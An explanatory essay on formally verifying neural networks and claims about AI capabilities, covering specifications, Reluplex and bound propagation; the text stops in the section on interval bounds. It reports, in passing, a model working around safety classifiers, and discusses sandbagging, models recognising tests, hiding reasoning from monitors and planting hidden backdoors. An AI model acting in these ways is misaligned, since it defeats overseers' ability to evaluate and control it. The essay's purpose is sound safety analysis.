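# Formal Verification of AI System Capabilities

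## What is formal verification, and how does it apply to a learned system?

Formal verification is the use of logic or mathematics to prove that a system meets a precise requirement in every case the requirement covers. Chip designers use it routinely on circuits, and programmers use it on software where a mistake would have serious consequences. Alan Turing's short 1949 paper, *Checking a Large Routine*, proved that a small program for computing factorials always stops and gives the right number. As Albarghouthi (2021) describes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Turing broke the program into single instructions, proved a small fact about each, and joined those facts into a proof about the whole. Proofs about programs still work this way, as do proofs about neural networks, the learned systems behind most present-day AI.

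Formal verification needs a mathematical model of the system, a specification and a proof. The model of a program describes what each instruction does to the values in memory. If the system acts on its surroundings, the model also describes what those surroundings may do. The specification states precisely which inputs it covers and what must be true of the outputs. The proof shows that the model meets the specification on all of those inputs.

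A proof of this kind applies only to a mathematical model of the system, and the real system may differ from it. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a binary search, a standard method for finding an entry in a sorted list, that Jon Bentley had proved correct in a well-known textbook. One line computed the midpoint of two positions as (low + high)/2. This is correct for mathematical integers, but the integers on a typical machine stop at 2³¹ − 1, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number, so the program fails on lists of roughly a billion entries or more. Bloch had put the same bug into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The specification is another weak point, because a system can satisfy a specification that is wrong (*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, 2026).

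### Why testing falls short

The usual alternative to proof is to run the system on some inputs and check the results. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) calculated how long it would take to test every case for one small component, a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, so at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. He argued that testing is the best one can do while treating the mechanism as a black box, and that a convincing demonstration has to use its internal structure.

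For a neural network that structure is simple to write down. A network consists of layers. Each node in a layer takes the numbers coming out of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up together with a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear step to the sum. The step that verification researchers have studied most is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

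The ReLU activation function passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the network's weights and biases until its outputs on example data are good enough. The weights and biases then stay fixed, so the network is an ordinary mathematical function f that turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers and always gives the same output for the same input.

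Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, sets two tiny networks side by side, each with two inputs and three ReLUs. The first computes

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂. The first term adds x₁ − x₂ if x₁ is the larger and nothing otherwise. So f returns the larger of its two inputs, for every pair of real numbers, and those three sentences are a complete proof. The second network has the same shape and less friendly weights:

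g(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07.

It is harder to see what g computes. Bollig reports that it outputs 3.049 at (3, 2) and 9.026 at (4, 9), which suggests that it, too, returns roughly the larger input. Suppose the specification requires the output to be within 0.1 of the larger input whenever both inputs are between 0 and 10. Both tests pass, but at (10, 0) the output is 10.853, an error of more than 0.8. The failures lie in a thin wedge where x₁ is well above zero and x₂ is close to zero. This wedge fills just under 4% of the square of allowed inputs, so twenty random tests would miss it nearly half the time.

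A narrower specification covers only pairs in which x₁ is no larger than x₂. For these pairs, the weighted sums inside the first two ReLUs are never negative, and the sum inside the third is never positive. The first two ReLUs therefore pass their sums on unchanged, the third outputs zero, and g reduces to 0.9972x₂ − 0.0048x₁ + 0.07. On the allowed inputs this differs from x₂ by at most 0.07, so the narrower specification holds at infinitely many points, and proving it required no tests. This is Turing's method, using a fact about each node instead of a fact about each instruction. The work grows quickly with the number of ReLUs, because n ReLUs can be on or off in up to 2ⁿ combinations, and much of the work of designing verification algorithms is finding ways to avoid checking most of them.

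### What a verifier does

The standard problem has the same form at any size. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write it as

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds,

where X is the set of allowed inputs and ψ is the property required of the output. (If the property compares the output with the input, as it did for g, one simply counts the input as part of the output.) For an image classifier, Albarghouthi takes a photograph c and lets X be every image whose pixels each differ from those of c by at most 0.1, on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1. The property ψ is that the predicted label stays the same.

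A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove such a statement. In practice, it looks for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false. The pair (10, 0) was a counterexample to the first specification for g. The property is false if the verifier finds a counterexample and true if it proves that X contains none. An ordinary search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove the property, because a proof has to rule out every x in X. Verifiers usually do this by reasoning about many inputs at once.

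An early application of formal verification produced all the possible outcomes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined 45 small networks from a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour. Their verifier proved that, with another aircraft directly ahead, none of the 42 networks to which this specification applied would ever advise "clear of conflict". It found a counterexample to a specification about consistent advice when the vertical separation is large, and it ran out of time on one about never advising a strong turn.

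Researchers judge verifiers by soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Some definitions, such as the one in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), also require its counterexamples to be genuine. A verifier is complete if it eventually finds a proof or a counterexample for every question of the kind it handles, with no limit on how long that takes. A sound but incomplete verifier may answer "unknown". Rossetti (2026), in *Formal Verification for Safe Intelligence*, warns against reading that answer as failure, because the property may be false or the verifier's approximations may just be too coarse to prove it.

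Soundness matters more than completeness, since a user who gets "unknown" knows that the property remains unproved, while a false "proved" can lead the user to trust a property that doesn't hold. Soundness is also harder to check from outside. A counterexample to a supposedly proved property reveals the verifier's error, but *SoundnessBench* (2024) observes that there is no ready test when only one tool reports a proof and no other can refute it. Computers round the numbers they calculate with, which can make a verifier unsound in practice. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding kept their own program from guaranteeing soundness.

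### How learned systems differ from ordinary software

In some respects, a trained network is easier to verify than a conventional program. Its weights and the order of its operations are known exactly. Many networks have no loops, and Albarghouthi notes that in the common kinds that do, the length of the input determines the number of repetitions. For conventional programs, working out whether and when a loop ends can be a large part of the proof.

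Learned systems are hard to verify because nobody has written down what the network should compute. Turing could compare his program with the mathematical definition of the factorial, but there is no such definition of a correct translation from English to Hindi, or of a picture of a cat. Developers train networks for these tasks because they cannot write the rules; as Bollig remarks, anyone who could state exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably not need the network. For most learned tasks, developers therefore cannot specify full correctness, only partial requirements, such as that a small change to an image should not change its label, or that a robot should not drive into an obstacle. Proving that a network meets several of these requirements does not establish that it recognises cats. Albarghouthi agrees with those who think that choosing the right specification is harder than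 proving that a system meets it, and for learned systems that seems right.

The weights also come without documentation. Dijkstra wanted programmers to write programs so that proofs about them would be manageable, and a programmer can say what each variable stands for. Training aims at good outputs and doesn't organize the weights in this way. Even with Bollig's two networks, a reader can understand one at a glance but has to work through the other's arithmetic case by case. In a network with millions of weights, a verifier usually has little to work with besides the arithmetic.

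Language models, the networks behind chatbots, can give different answers to the same prompt, which is the text a user supplies. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network returns a probability for each token that could come next. The surrounding program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks a marker that ends the answer. This random picking is called sampling. The function f is as fixed as in the examples above, but because sampling is random, a claim about "the answer" has to be about a probability or about every answer that sampling could produce.

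Many language models can also use tools, such as web search or code execution, and the results come back as further text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model from the AI system, which adds components such as a chat interface, content filters and software that lets the model plan and act. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains one or more models. A theorem about f covers the system's other components only if the mathematical model includes them.

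### Four meanings of "verification"

Writers on AI use the word "verification" for at least four activities. One is proving a property of a model, as described above. Another is testing a model, where the vocabulary can be misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers who alternate further training with tests until the model meets "desired specifications", but passing those tests proves nothing about untested inputs.

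Verification can also mean checking a model's answers. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification* (2026) counts an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks through tools, as verifying its work when it runs tests on a finished program, compiles it or inspects the files it has produced. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists checks ranging from compilers and test suites to a second model acting as judge and review by a human expert. Such checks can also be formal. For example, a proof assistant such as Lean is a program that can confirm a model's formal mathematical proof by checking every step. This establishes the theorem, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's next proof will be right or that the model can reliably prove theorems of that kind.

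In international relations, verification means checking that a party keeps an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance, and its "Verifier" is a state rather than a program. The methods are mostly physical and institutional. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes security features in AI chips, devices that monitor the chips from outside, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief for the United Nations uses "AI verification" to mean independently attesting how a system was trained, what capabilities it shows and whether its safety testing was done properly. This usage mixes claims about a model with claims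 about its developer's conduct.

The focus here is on proofs about models, with agreements between states discussed only where such proofs could support them. Baker and colleagues give one example: an inspector may need to confirm that a declared model has the properties its owner claims, and a proof could confirm some of those properties.

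## Which claims about an AI system's capabilities can be stated precisely enough to prove?

A verifier works on formulas, but most claims about what an AI system can do are in ordinary language. For example, a developer may write that a model can fix software bugs, or that it cannot give a novice serious help with a weapon. Some such claims translate into logic with little loss of meaning. Nobody has found a translation for others, so a proof can only address a substitute for the claim.

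### The logic of "can" and "cannot"

What a language model does depends on how people use it. Researchers use the word elicitation for the prompts, tools and further training that bring out what a model can do. Let E be a set of elicitations, and let s(e) be the probability that the model succeeds at some task when someone uses elicitation e. The probability covers both the random choice of a problem and the random sampling of tokens. "It can do the task" then becomes

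for some e in E, s(e) ≥ p,

and "it cannot do the task" becomes

for every e in E, s(e) < p.

A guarantee that s(e) ≥ p for a stated e is a lower bound on the capability, and a guarantee that the system cannot do something is an upper bound. A claim that a system does something reliably specifies how the system is used and covers every input in some set. Verifiers already handle claims of this form.

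Without the cutoff p, nearly every "can" would be true. A language model gives each possible next token a score and turns the scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities with a function called softmax. In the definition that Bollig gives, token i gets the probability

exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Language models compute token probabilities with softmax, which uses exponentials and so never gives a token zero probability. Under plain sampling, a model can therefore produce any finite text. Even an untrained model can write a correct proof of any provable theorem, though the probability is far too small to matter. Many deployed systems drop the least likely tokens before sampling, which makes some texts impossible, but this has little to do with the model's abilities.

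The set E needs limits too. A model that can copy text can output any recipe that a user types into the prompt, and the user learns nothing from it. Claims about dangerous help are therefore usually comparisons between what a person achieves with the model and what the same person achieves without it. Evaluators call the difference uplift. If s(e) is now the person's chance of success with the model, and s₀ the chance without it, the claim becomes

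for every e in E, s(e) − s₀ < δ,

for some small δ that somebody has to choose.

A single successful elicitation establishes that a system can do something, but establishing that it cannot requires ruling out every elicitation in E. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts that are exactly 20 tokens long. By comparison, Dijkstra thought it hopeless to exhaustively test a multiplier with about 10¹⁶ cases. Real prompts can run to thousands of tokens, and a user can combine any of them with tools that return more text.

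If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can also train the model further. Write R(w, B) for all the weights that someone could reach from the published weights w with a training run costing at most B. The claim is now

for every w′ in R(w, B) and every e in E, s(w′, e) < p.

This statement covers a whole family of networks, and which networks belong to the family depends on every set of training data that somebody might choose. A proof about w alone may be of very little use. For example, Bollig's network f returns the larger of its two inputs. If we multiply its output by an extra weight c and set c to 0, the new network outputs zero everywhere, so we can prove in one line that it cannot return the larger of two positive numbers.

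Suppose this network is now trained on a single example, the input (3, 2) with the target output 3. The squared error is (3c − 3)², and its slope at c = 0 is −18. The slope with respect to every other weight is zero, because c multiplies everything they contribute and c is 0. One training step with step size 1/18 therefore moves c from 0 to 1 and changes nothing else, and the network again returns the larger of any two numbers. The one-line proof was correct, but it covered only the network with c = 0, which was one training step away from having the ability.

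### Properties that have a formula

A verifier's standard form for a property is a condition that the output must meet for every allowed input. Many useful properties fit this form or a slight extension of it.

The most direct is correct output on a whole region of inputs. If t(x) is the right answer for x, the statement is

for every x in X, |f(x) − t(x)| ≤ δ.

Bollig's second network, g, satisfies the property with δ = 0.07 when both inputs are between 0 and 10 and x₁ is no larger than x₂. Here t(x) is the larger input. The property can be stated only if someone can write down t, at least for the region X.

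It takes less knowledge to state that a network never produces certain outputs:

for every x in X, f(x) is not in B.

The collision-avoidance result of Katz and colleagues has this form, with "clear of conflict" as the forbidden output. Stating it requires knowing which advice would be wrong, but not which is best. For a language model under plain sampling, the statement is false for every text in B because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so the claim has to limit the probability instead. A developer can also make the original statement true by adding a filter that blocks the listed texts, but the filter won't block paraphrases.

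A success rate is a statement about a distribution D, meaning a rule for how often each input turns up:

the probability that f(x) is correct, for x drawn from D, is at least p.

We can calculate this exactly for g. If both inputs are uniformly random between 0 and 10, g is within 0.1 of the larger input 96.2% of the time. If x₂ is always 0 and only x₁ varies, the same network is wrong 96.2% of the time. The rate depends on both the network and the input distribution, so it guarantees nothing for a user whose inputs follow a different distribution. Estimating such rates from samples, with a stated margin of error, is a separate subject.

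Verification researchers have given most attention to bounded change under small changes of input. Local robustness at an input x is the statement

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) has the same label as f(x),

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. Albarghouthi's photograph, with each pixel allowed to shift by 0.1, is a case of this. The formula does not mention the truth, so a classifier that labels a cat as a dog, and goes on doing so for every nearby image, is perfectly robust. Fairness has a similar formula if one takes it to mean that similar people should get similar outcomes. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, set this beside group fairness, which requires each outcome to be equally common in every protected group, and they note that the two notions can seem to conflict. A proof of "fairness" therefore has to state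 which formula it proves.

Monotonicity means that raising an input never lowers the output:

if x₁ ≤ x₁′, then f(x₁, x₂) ≤ f(x₁′, x₂).

A lender might want this of a network that scores applicants by income. Bollig's f has the property, but g lacks it, since raising the first input from 0 to 5 while the second stays at 5 lowers the output from 5.056 to 5.032. Physical limits are simpler still, requiring a ≤ f(x) ≤ b for every allowed x. For instance, a predicted stopping distance must never be negative. For a network that controls a machine, the limit may involve time. In Bollig's example, whenever a quantity reaches a critical threshold, it must soon fall below that threshold again.

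Developers often compress a network, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits, and would like to know that the smaller version behaves like the original. Equivalence up to a tolerance δ is the statement

for every x in X, ‖f(x) − f̃(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where f̃ is the compressed version. Whether g could stand in for f, for instance, depends on X, because the two nearly agree where x₁ is no larger than x₂ and differ by more than 0.8 at (10, 0). If δ is small enough, results about the original carry over to the copy with a known loss. Monotonicity and equivalence both compare the outputs of two runs. A verifier can handle this by placing two networks side by side and treating the pair as one larger network, at the price of roughly twice as many ReLUs.

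A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern that makes the network give an output of an attacker's choosing whenever it appears in the input. If T is a set of possible patterns, y* is the attacker's output and x ⊕ t stands for the input x with the pattern t added, the absence of a trigger is the statement

for every t in T there is some x in X with f(x ⊕ t) ≠ y*.

This statement is harder than the others because it alternates between "for every" and "there is". It also depends heavily on T. A proof about stickers of up to nine pixels in the corner of an image does not rule out a trigger made of faint stripes. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that an attacker can plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find for anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

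In the table, a practical network is one trained for a real task, and a toy network is one used mainly to try out a method.

| Claim | What somebody must supply | Where proofs exist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output on a region | A formula for the right answer | Small practical networks |
| Output never produced | A list of forbidden outputs | Small practical networks, including the collision-avoidance prototype |
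| Success rate | A distribution of inputs | Small practical networks with few inputs |
| Local robustness | A distance ε | Image classifiers, including fairly large ones |
| Monotonicity, physical limits | A direction or a range | Small practical networks |
| Equivalence of two versions | A tolerance δ | Small practical networks and their compressed copies |
| No hidden trigger | A set of possible triggers | Toy image classifiers |
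| Cannot do a task under any elicitation | The set E, a test of success and a cutoff p | No large language model |
| Recognises cats, translates correctly | No agreed formula | None |
| Gives no useful help with a weapon | No agreed formula | None |

Networks that count as "fairly large" in neural network verification are still small compared with large language models. According to Dolcetti and colleagues, the benchmarks in the field's main competition use networks with a few hundred to a few million parameters, while a large language model can have hundreds of billions.

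### The specification problem

The public and regulators tend to care most about the claims at the bottom of the table, which are hard to state precisely. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) gave the classic account of this difficulty in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. Their example is the part of a self-driving car that tells people from other objects. They conclude that writing a specification for such a component is hard, and perhaps impossible where the task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.

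Seshia and colleagues avoid having to define a pedestrian by specifying the behavior of the whole car. While the car is moving, its distance from every object must stay above some minimum, which can be written in one line of mathematics. A component such as the camera network then matters only through its effect on that distance. But the verifier also needs a mathematical description of the traffic, and Seshia and colleagues concede that for a city at rush hour it may be impossible even to list the variables such a description should contain. If the description instead allows the other drivers to do anything, the verifier reports so many far-fetched collisions that its output is useless.

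The same move is much less promising for a chatbot and a weapon. A specification of the whole system would be something like "nobody builds a weapon with the model's help", and the environment would have to include the user's training, equipment, patience and other sources of information. Nobody has a usable model of that. (Harm to the physical world raises further problems even where such a model exists.)

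The alternative is to define a set H of answers whose text gives useful help. A list of forbidden words is precise, but it includes toxicology textbooks and misses any useful answer that avoids the words. A list of known recipes leaves out every new design. Defining H as the texts that raise a reader's chance of success by more than δ comes closest to what people mean, but then whether a text is in H depends on what the reader already knows. This definition also misses help that someone spreads over many answers, each of which adds almost nothing. Capturing that kind of help requires a property of the whole set of conversations, perhaps on several accounts, rather than of any single output.

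Claims about generated text are harder to state precisely than claims about classifiers. Dolcetti and colleagues observe that even identifying the properties to verify is harder for generative models, and the properties they suggest, such as similar outputs for similar inputs, stay close to what a formula can express. Dalrymple and colleagues, who are optimistic about formal guarantees, grant that neither "harm" nor "causation" is easy to formalise in general. They point to theoretical proposals for both, and to cases where engineers can define harm for one particular setting. Such definitions seem feasible for a factory robot but offer little for a general-purpose model, which has no particular setting.

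### A second model in place of the formula

The usual substitute for a missing formula is a second model. Developers collect examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers, have people label them, and train a labeller C that gives any answer y a score between 0 and 1. The labeller flags an answer if the score reaches a cutoff τ. The specification is now

for every x in X, C(f(x)) < τ,

and it is as precise as anyone could wish. If f and C are both networks, a verifier can feed the output of f into C and treat the two as a single network. (For a language model it would have to cover every answer that sampling could produce, or bound the probability of a flagged one.)

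If the verifier succeeds, it proves that f produces no answer flagged by the labeller C. The developer wanted to know that f produces no harmful answer, which follows only if C flags every harmful answer that f can produce. Proving this about C would require a formula for "harmful", and the developer used a labeller because there was no such formula.

A labeller's high accuracy does not show that a model verified against it is harmless. If 10 of 1,000 possible answers are harmful, and the labeller flags nine of them and nothing else, it is right on 999 answers. A model proven never to produce a flagged answer could still give the tenth harmful answer to every prompt. Any harmful answers the verified model can still produce are ones the labeller misses, so the labeller's accuracy on a typical sample reveals little about them. The danger grows if the developer keeps adjusting the model until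 the proof succeeds, because the adjustments may remove the answers the labeller flags and leave the harmful ones it misses.

Labellers also flag harmless content, so the flagged set differs from the harmful set in practice as well as in theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, describes classifiers that block risky requests about cybersecurity. Anthropic set them with a wide safety margin and expects them to keep blocking some benign requests. Its monitoring of internal use also found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers to finish a user's task.

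Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or a learned distribution over them, because any single one may be inadequate. With several labellers, a harmful answer goes undetected only if all of them miss it. This helps if their mistakes are unrelated, but labellers trained on similar data may well miss the same answers, and the theorem still covers only their combined verdict.

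A proof about a labeller's verdict has some value because it would show that no prompt in X can bring out a flagged answer, which no amount of testing can show. But a developer who runs the model on its own servers can get nearly the same guarantee by checking each answer with C before releasing it. The proof adds most where users hold the weights and could remove the check, but those users could also retrain the model, and the proof would not cover the retrained model.

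### Judgements that now rest on tests

Developers and evaluators already claim that the most capable models cannot do certain things, and they base these claims on tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved. METR reported that it could not upper-bound the model's capabilities with these tasks and would have to develop more hard ones. It still judged the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. For its preliminary assessment of the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire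 and an interview. METR also had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own.

Anthropic uses thresholds for chemical and biological weapons capabilities that are far from mathematical formulas. According to the Anthropic system card, a model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". In November 2026 it judged that the successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2 either.

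*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's published evidence for the newer model. Teams used the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the phage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model judged novelty badly.

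Mowshowitz, a commentator who regularly reviews such documents, agrees that the model had not crossed the threshold, but he complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have triggered it. In the notation used above, s is measured but p is not stated. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happens. Both points seem right. A feasibility score also does not establish that the model can replace rare expert talent. The graders act as the labeller here, and the conclusion is about their verdict.

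The exercise also gives an example of weak elicitation. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model's ability. A low score from such a team may therefore reflect the software around the model. The test did not include better software, which would be another member of E.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would be harder to notice. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every empirical evaluation relies on test inputs resembling those in real use, so it has difficulty ruling out a system that detects features unique to the test and behaves differently there. The system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging. This is less reassuring because the card also places the model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what its written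 reasoning shows and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledges that those capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes and that models might recognise tests more often than it believes. A proof over all inputs would not have this weakness, because it would cover both inputs that look like tests and inputs that don't.

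Results also depend on which version of a model evaluators test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The weights may therefore be capable of something that Fable cannot do because of its safeguards. For this reason, Anthropic runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. On a test of automated influence campaigns, that version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range linked to one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets. Removing safeguards is a milder form of elicitation than further training, which could bring back skills that a test of the original weights would not show, as it did for the network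 with c = 0.

Conclusions about safety can depend heavily on these upper bounds. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR the claim that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim is true, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and used only the internal version of the report. If limited capability is what keeps the risk low, the safety argument depends on showing what the models cannot do, and it weakens with each more capable model.

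A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive private data and agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic had revised in the same Risk Report. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for this capability. He cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If the threshold were an agreed formula, Anthropic, METR and Mowshowitz could still dispute whether it was the right one, but whether a given model satisfied it would be a question for measurement or proof.

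## How does a verifier prove a property of a neural network?

A verifier can encode a network exactly and search for a counterexample, or it can compute limits that the network's output never crosses. The best tools today combine the two. A network small enough to work through by hand shows how. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and it computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

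y = h₁ − h₂.

The property to prove is that y ≥ −0.25 for every allowed input. This is true because y never falls below 0, but a verifier has to prove the property using steps that would also work on a network with thousands of ReLUs.

Many other properties can be stated as a lower limit on a single number. An image classifier gives each label a score and picks the label with the highest score. To prove that a picture keeps the label "cat", a verifier can take y to be the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog", prove that y stays positive, and do the same for every other label. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beta-CROWN* that the subtraction can be treated as one more layer of the network.

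### Encoding the network exactly

Everything in the example is linear except the ReLUs. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, quickly decides whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. If the ReLUs were linear too, a verifier could give it the network's equations together with the condition y ≤ −0.25, and the property would hold if there were no solution.

The simplex algorithm can't handle ReLUs directly, because each ReLU follows one linear rule for positive inputs and another for negative ones. A program could run simplex once for every combination of rules, but a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

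Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' algorithm, delays this choice as long as possible. It gives each ReLU two variables, b for the input and f for the output, and temporarily allows values that violate f = max(b, 0). In the example, b₁ = x₁ + x₂, b₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = f₁ − f₂. Since neither x₁ nor x₂ is ever negative, b₁ is never negative either, so f₁ always equals b₁ and the first ReLU requires no choice. The second is undecided, meaning its input can be positive or negative. One possible run goes as follows.

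1. Set every variable to 0. This gives y = 0, which is too high, since the search is for a point with y ≤ −0.25.
2. Raise f₂ to 0.25, so that y = −0.25. All the linear conditions now hold, but f₂ is 0.25 while ReLU(b₂) is 0.
3. Repair this pair by raising b₂ to 0.25, which means raising x₁ to 0.25. That also raises f₁ to 0.25, so y is back at 0.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Each round raises x₁ by another 0.25, and after four rounds x₁ has reached its limit of 1 with y still at 0.
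5. Split into two cases. If b₂ ≥ 0, then f₂ = b₂ and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0. If b₂ ≤ 0, then f₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0. Both cases contradict y ≤ −0.25, so there is no counterexample.

Katz and colleagues' program splits on a ReLU only after trying to fix it five times. These repairs often succeed. In a small demonstration, the program looked for an input that makes a two-ReLU network output at least 0.5, and it found one without splitting. Each split also adds a condition from which the program can derive tighter limits on other variables. On the collision-avoidance networks, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. When the program reaches a contradiction, it works out which split caused it. If it has made eight nested splits and the fifth is responsible, it can undo the last three at once without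 exploring their alternatives.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex on these networks. Katz and colleagues tested five of them on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours per query. The best, a commercial optimiser called Gurobi, solved three and timed out on every query that required splitting into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds.

Reluplex's successor is Marabou. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, version 2.0 adds up how far each ReLU's assigned output is from the correct value for its input, then tries to reduce that total to zero, at which point it has a genuine counterexample. In the example, y ≤ −0.25 requires f₂ to be at least x₁ + x₂ + 0.25, but the correct value, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is never more than x₁ + x₂, so the total cannot fall below 0.25. However, a search can also get stuck above zero when a counterexample exists,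 so a proof still needs case splits. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the original Reluplex method to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image.

Another exact encoding turns the network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided ReLU gets a switch a that is either 0 or 1. For h₂ the constraints are

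h₂ ≥ 0,

h₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂,

h₂ ≤ a,

h₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 1 − a.

With a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h₂ to equal x₁ − x₂. With a = 0, the first and third force it to be 0. The solver then minimizes y. It usually starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, because that makes the problem linear. In the example, this gives y = −0.5, at x₁ = x₂ = 0 with a = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.5. No real input produces those values, because a must be 0 or 1, so the solver tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately. The smallest y is 0 in both cases, which proves the property and gives the exact minimum.

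Writing these constraints requires knowing limits on x₁ − x₂ beforehand. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, which is why a has an unwritten coefficient of 1 in the third constraint and a 1 appears in the last. With looser limits the constraints would still be correct, but the solver would get a worse first answer and have more work to do, so good limits matter even for exact methods.

### Interval bounds

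The simplest form of bound propagation, and the one that takes the least computation, finds an interval that must contain each value in the network. To get the lower limit of a weighted sum, the verifier multiplies each positive weight by the lower limit of its input and each negative weight by the upper limit of its input, then adds the results. For the upper limit, it swaps the two. Since a ReLU never decreases as its input grows, applying it to both ends of an interval gives the limits of its output.

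In the example, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does as well. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The smallest h₁ minus the largest h₂ is 0 − 1, which gives

y ≥ −1.

This bound is correct but too weak to prove y ≥ −0.25. The output could be −1 only if h₁ = 0, which requires x₁ = 0, and h₂ = 1, which requires x₁ = 1. These conditions can't both hold, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for h₁ and h₂ depending on the same inputs.

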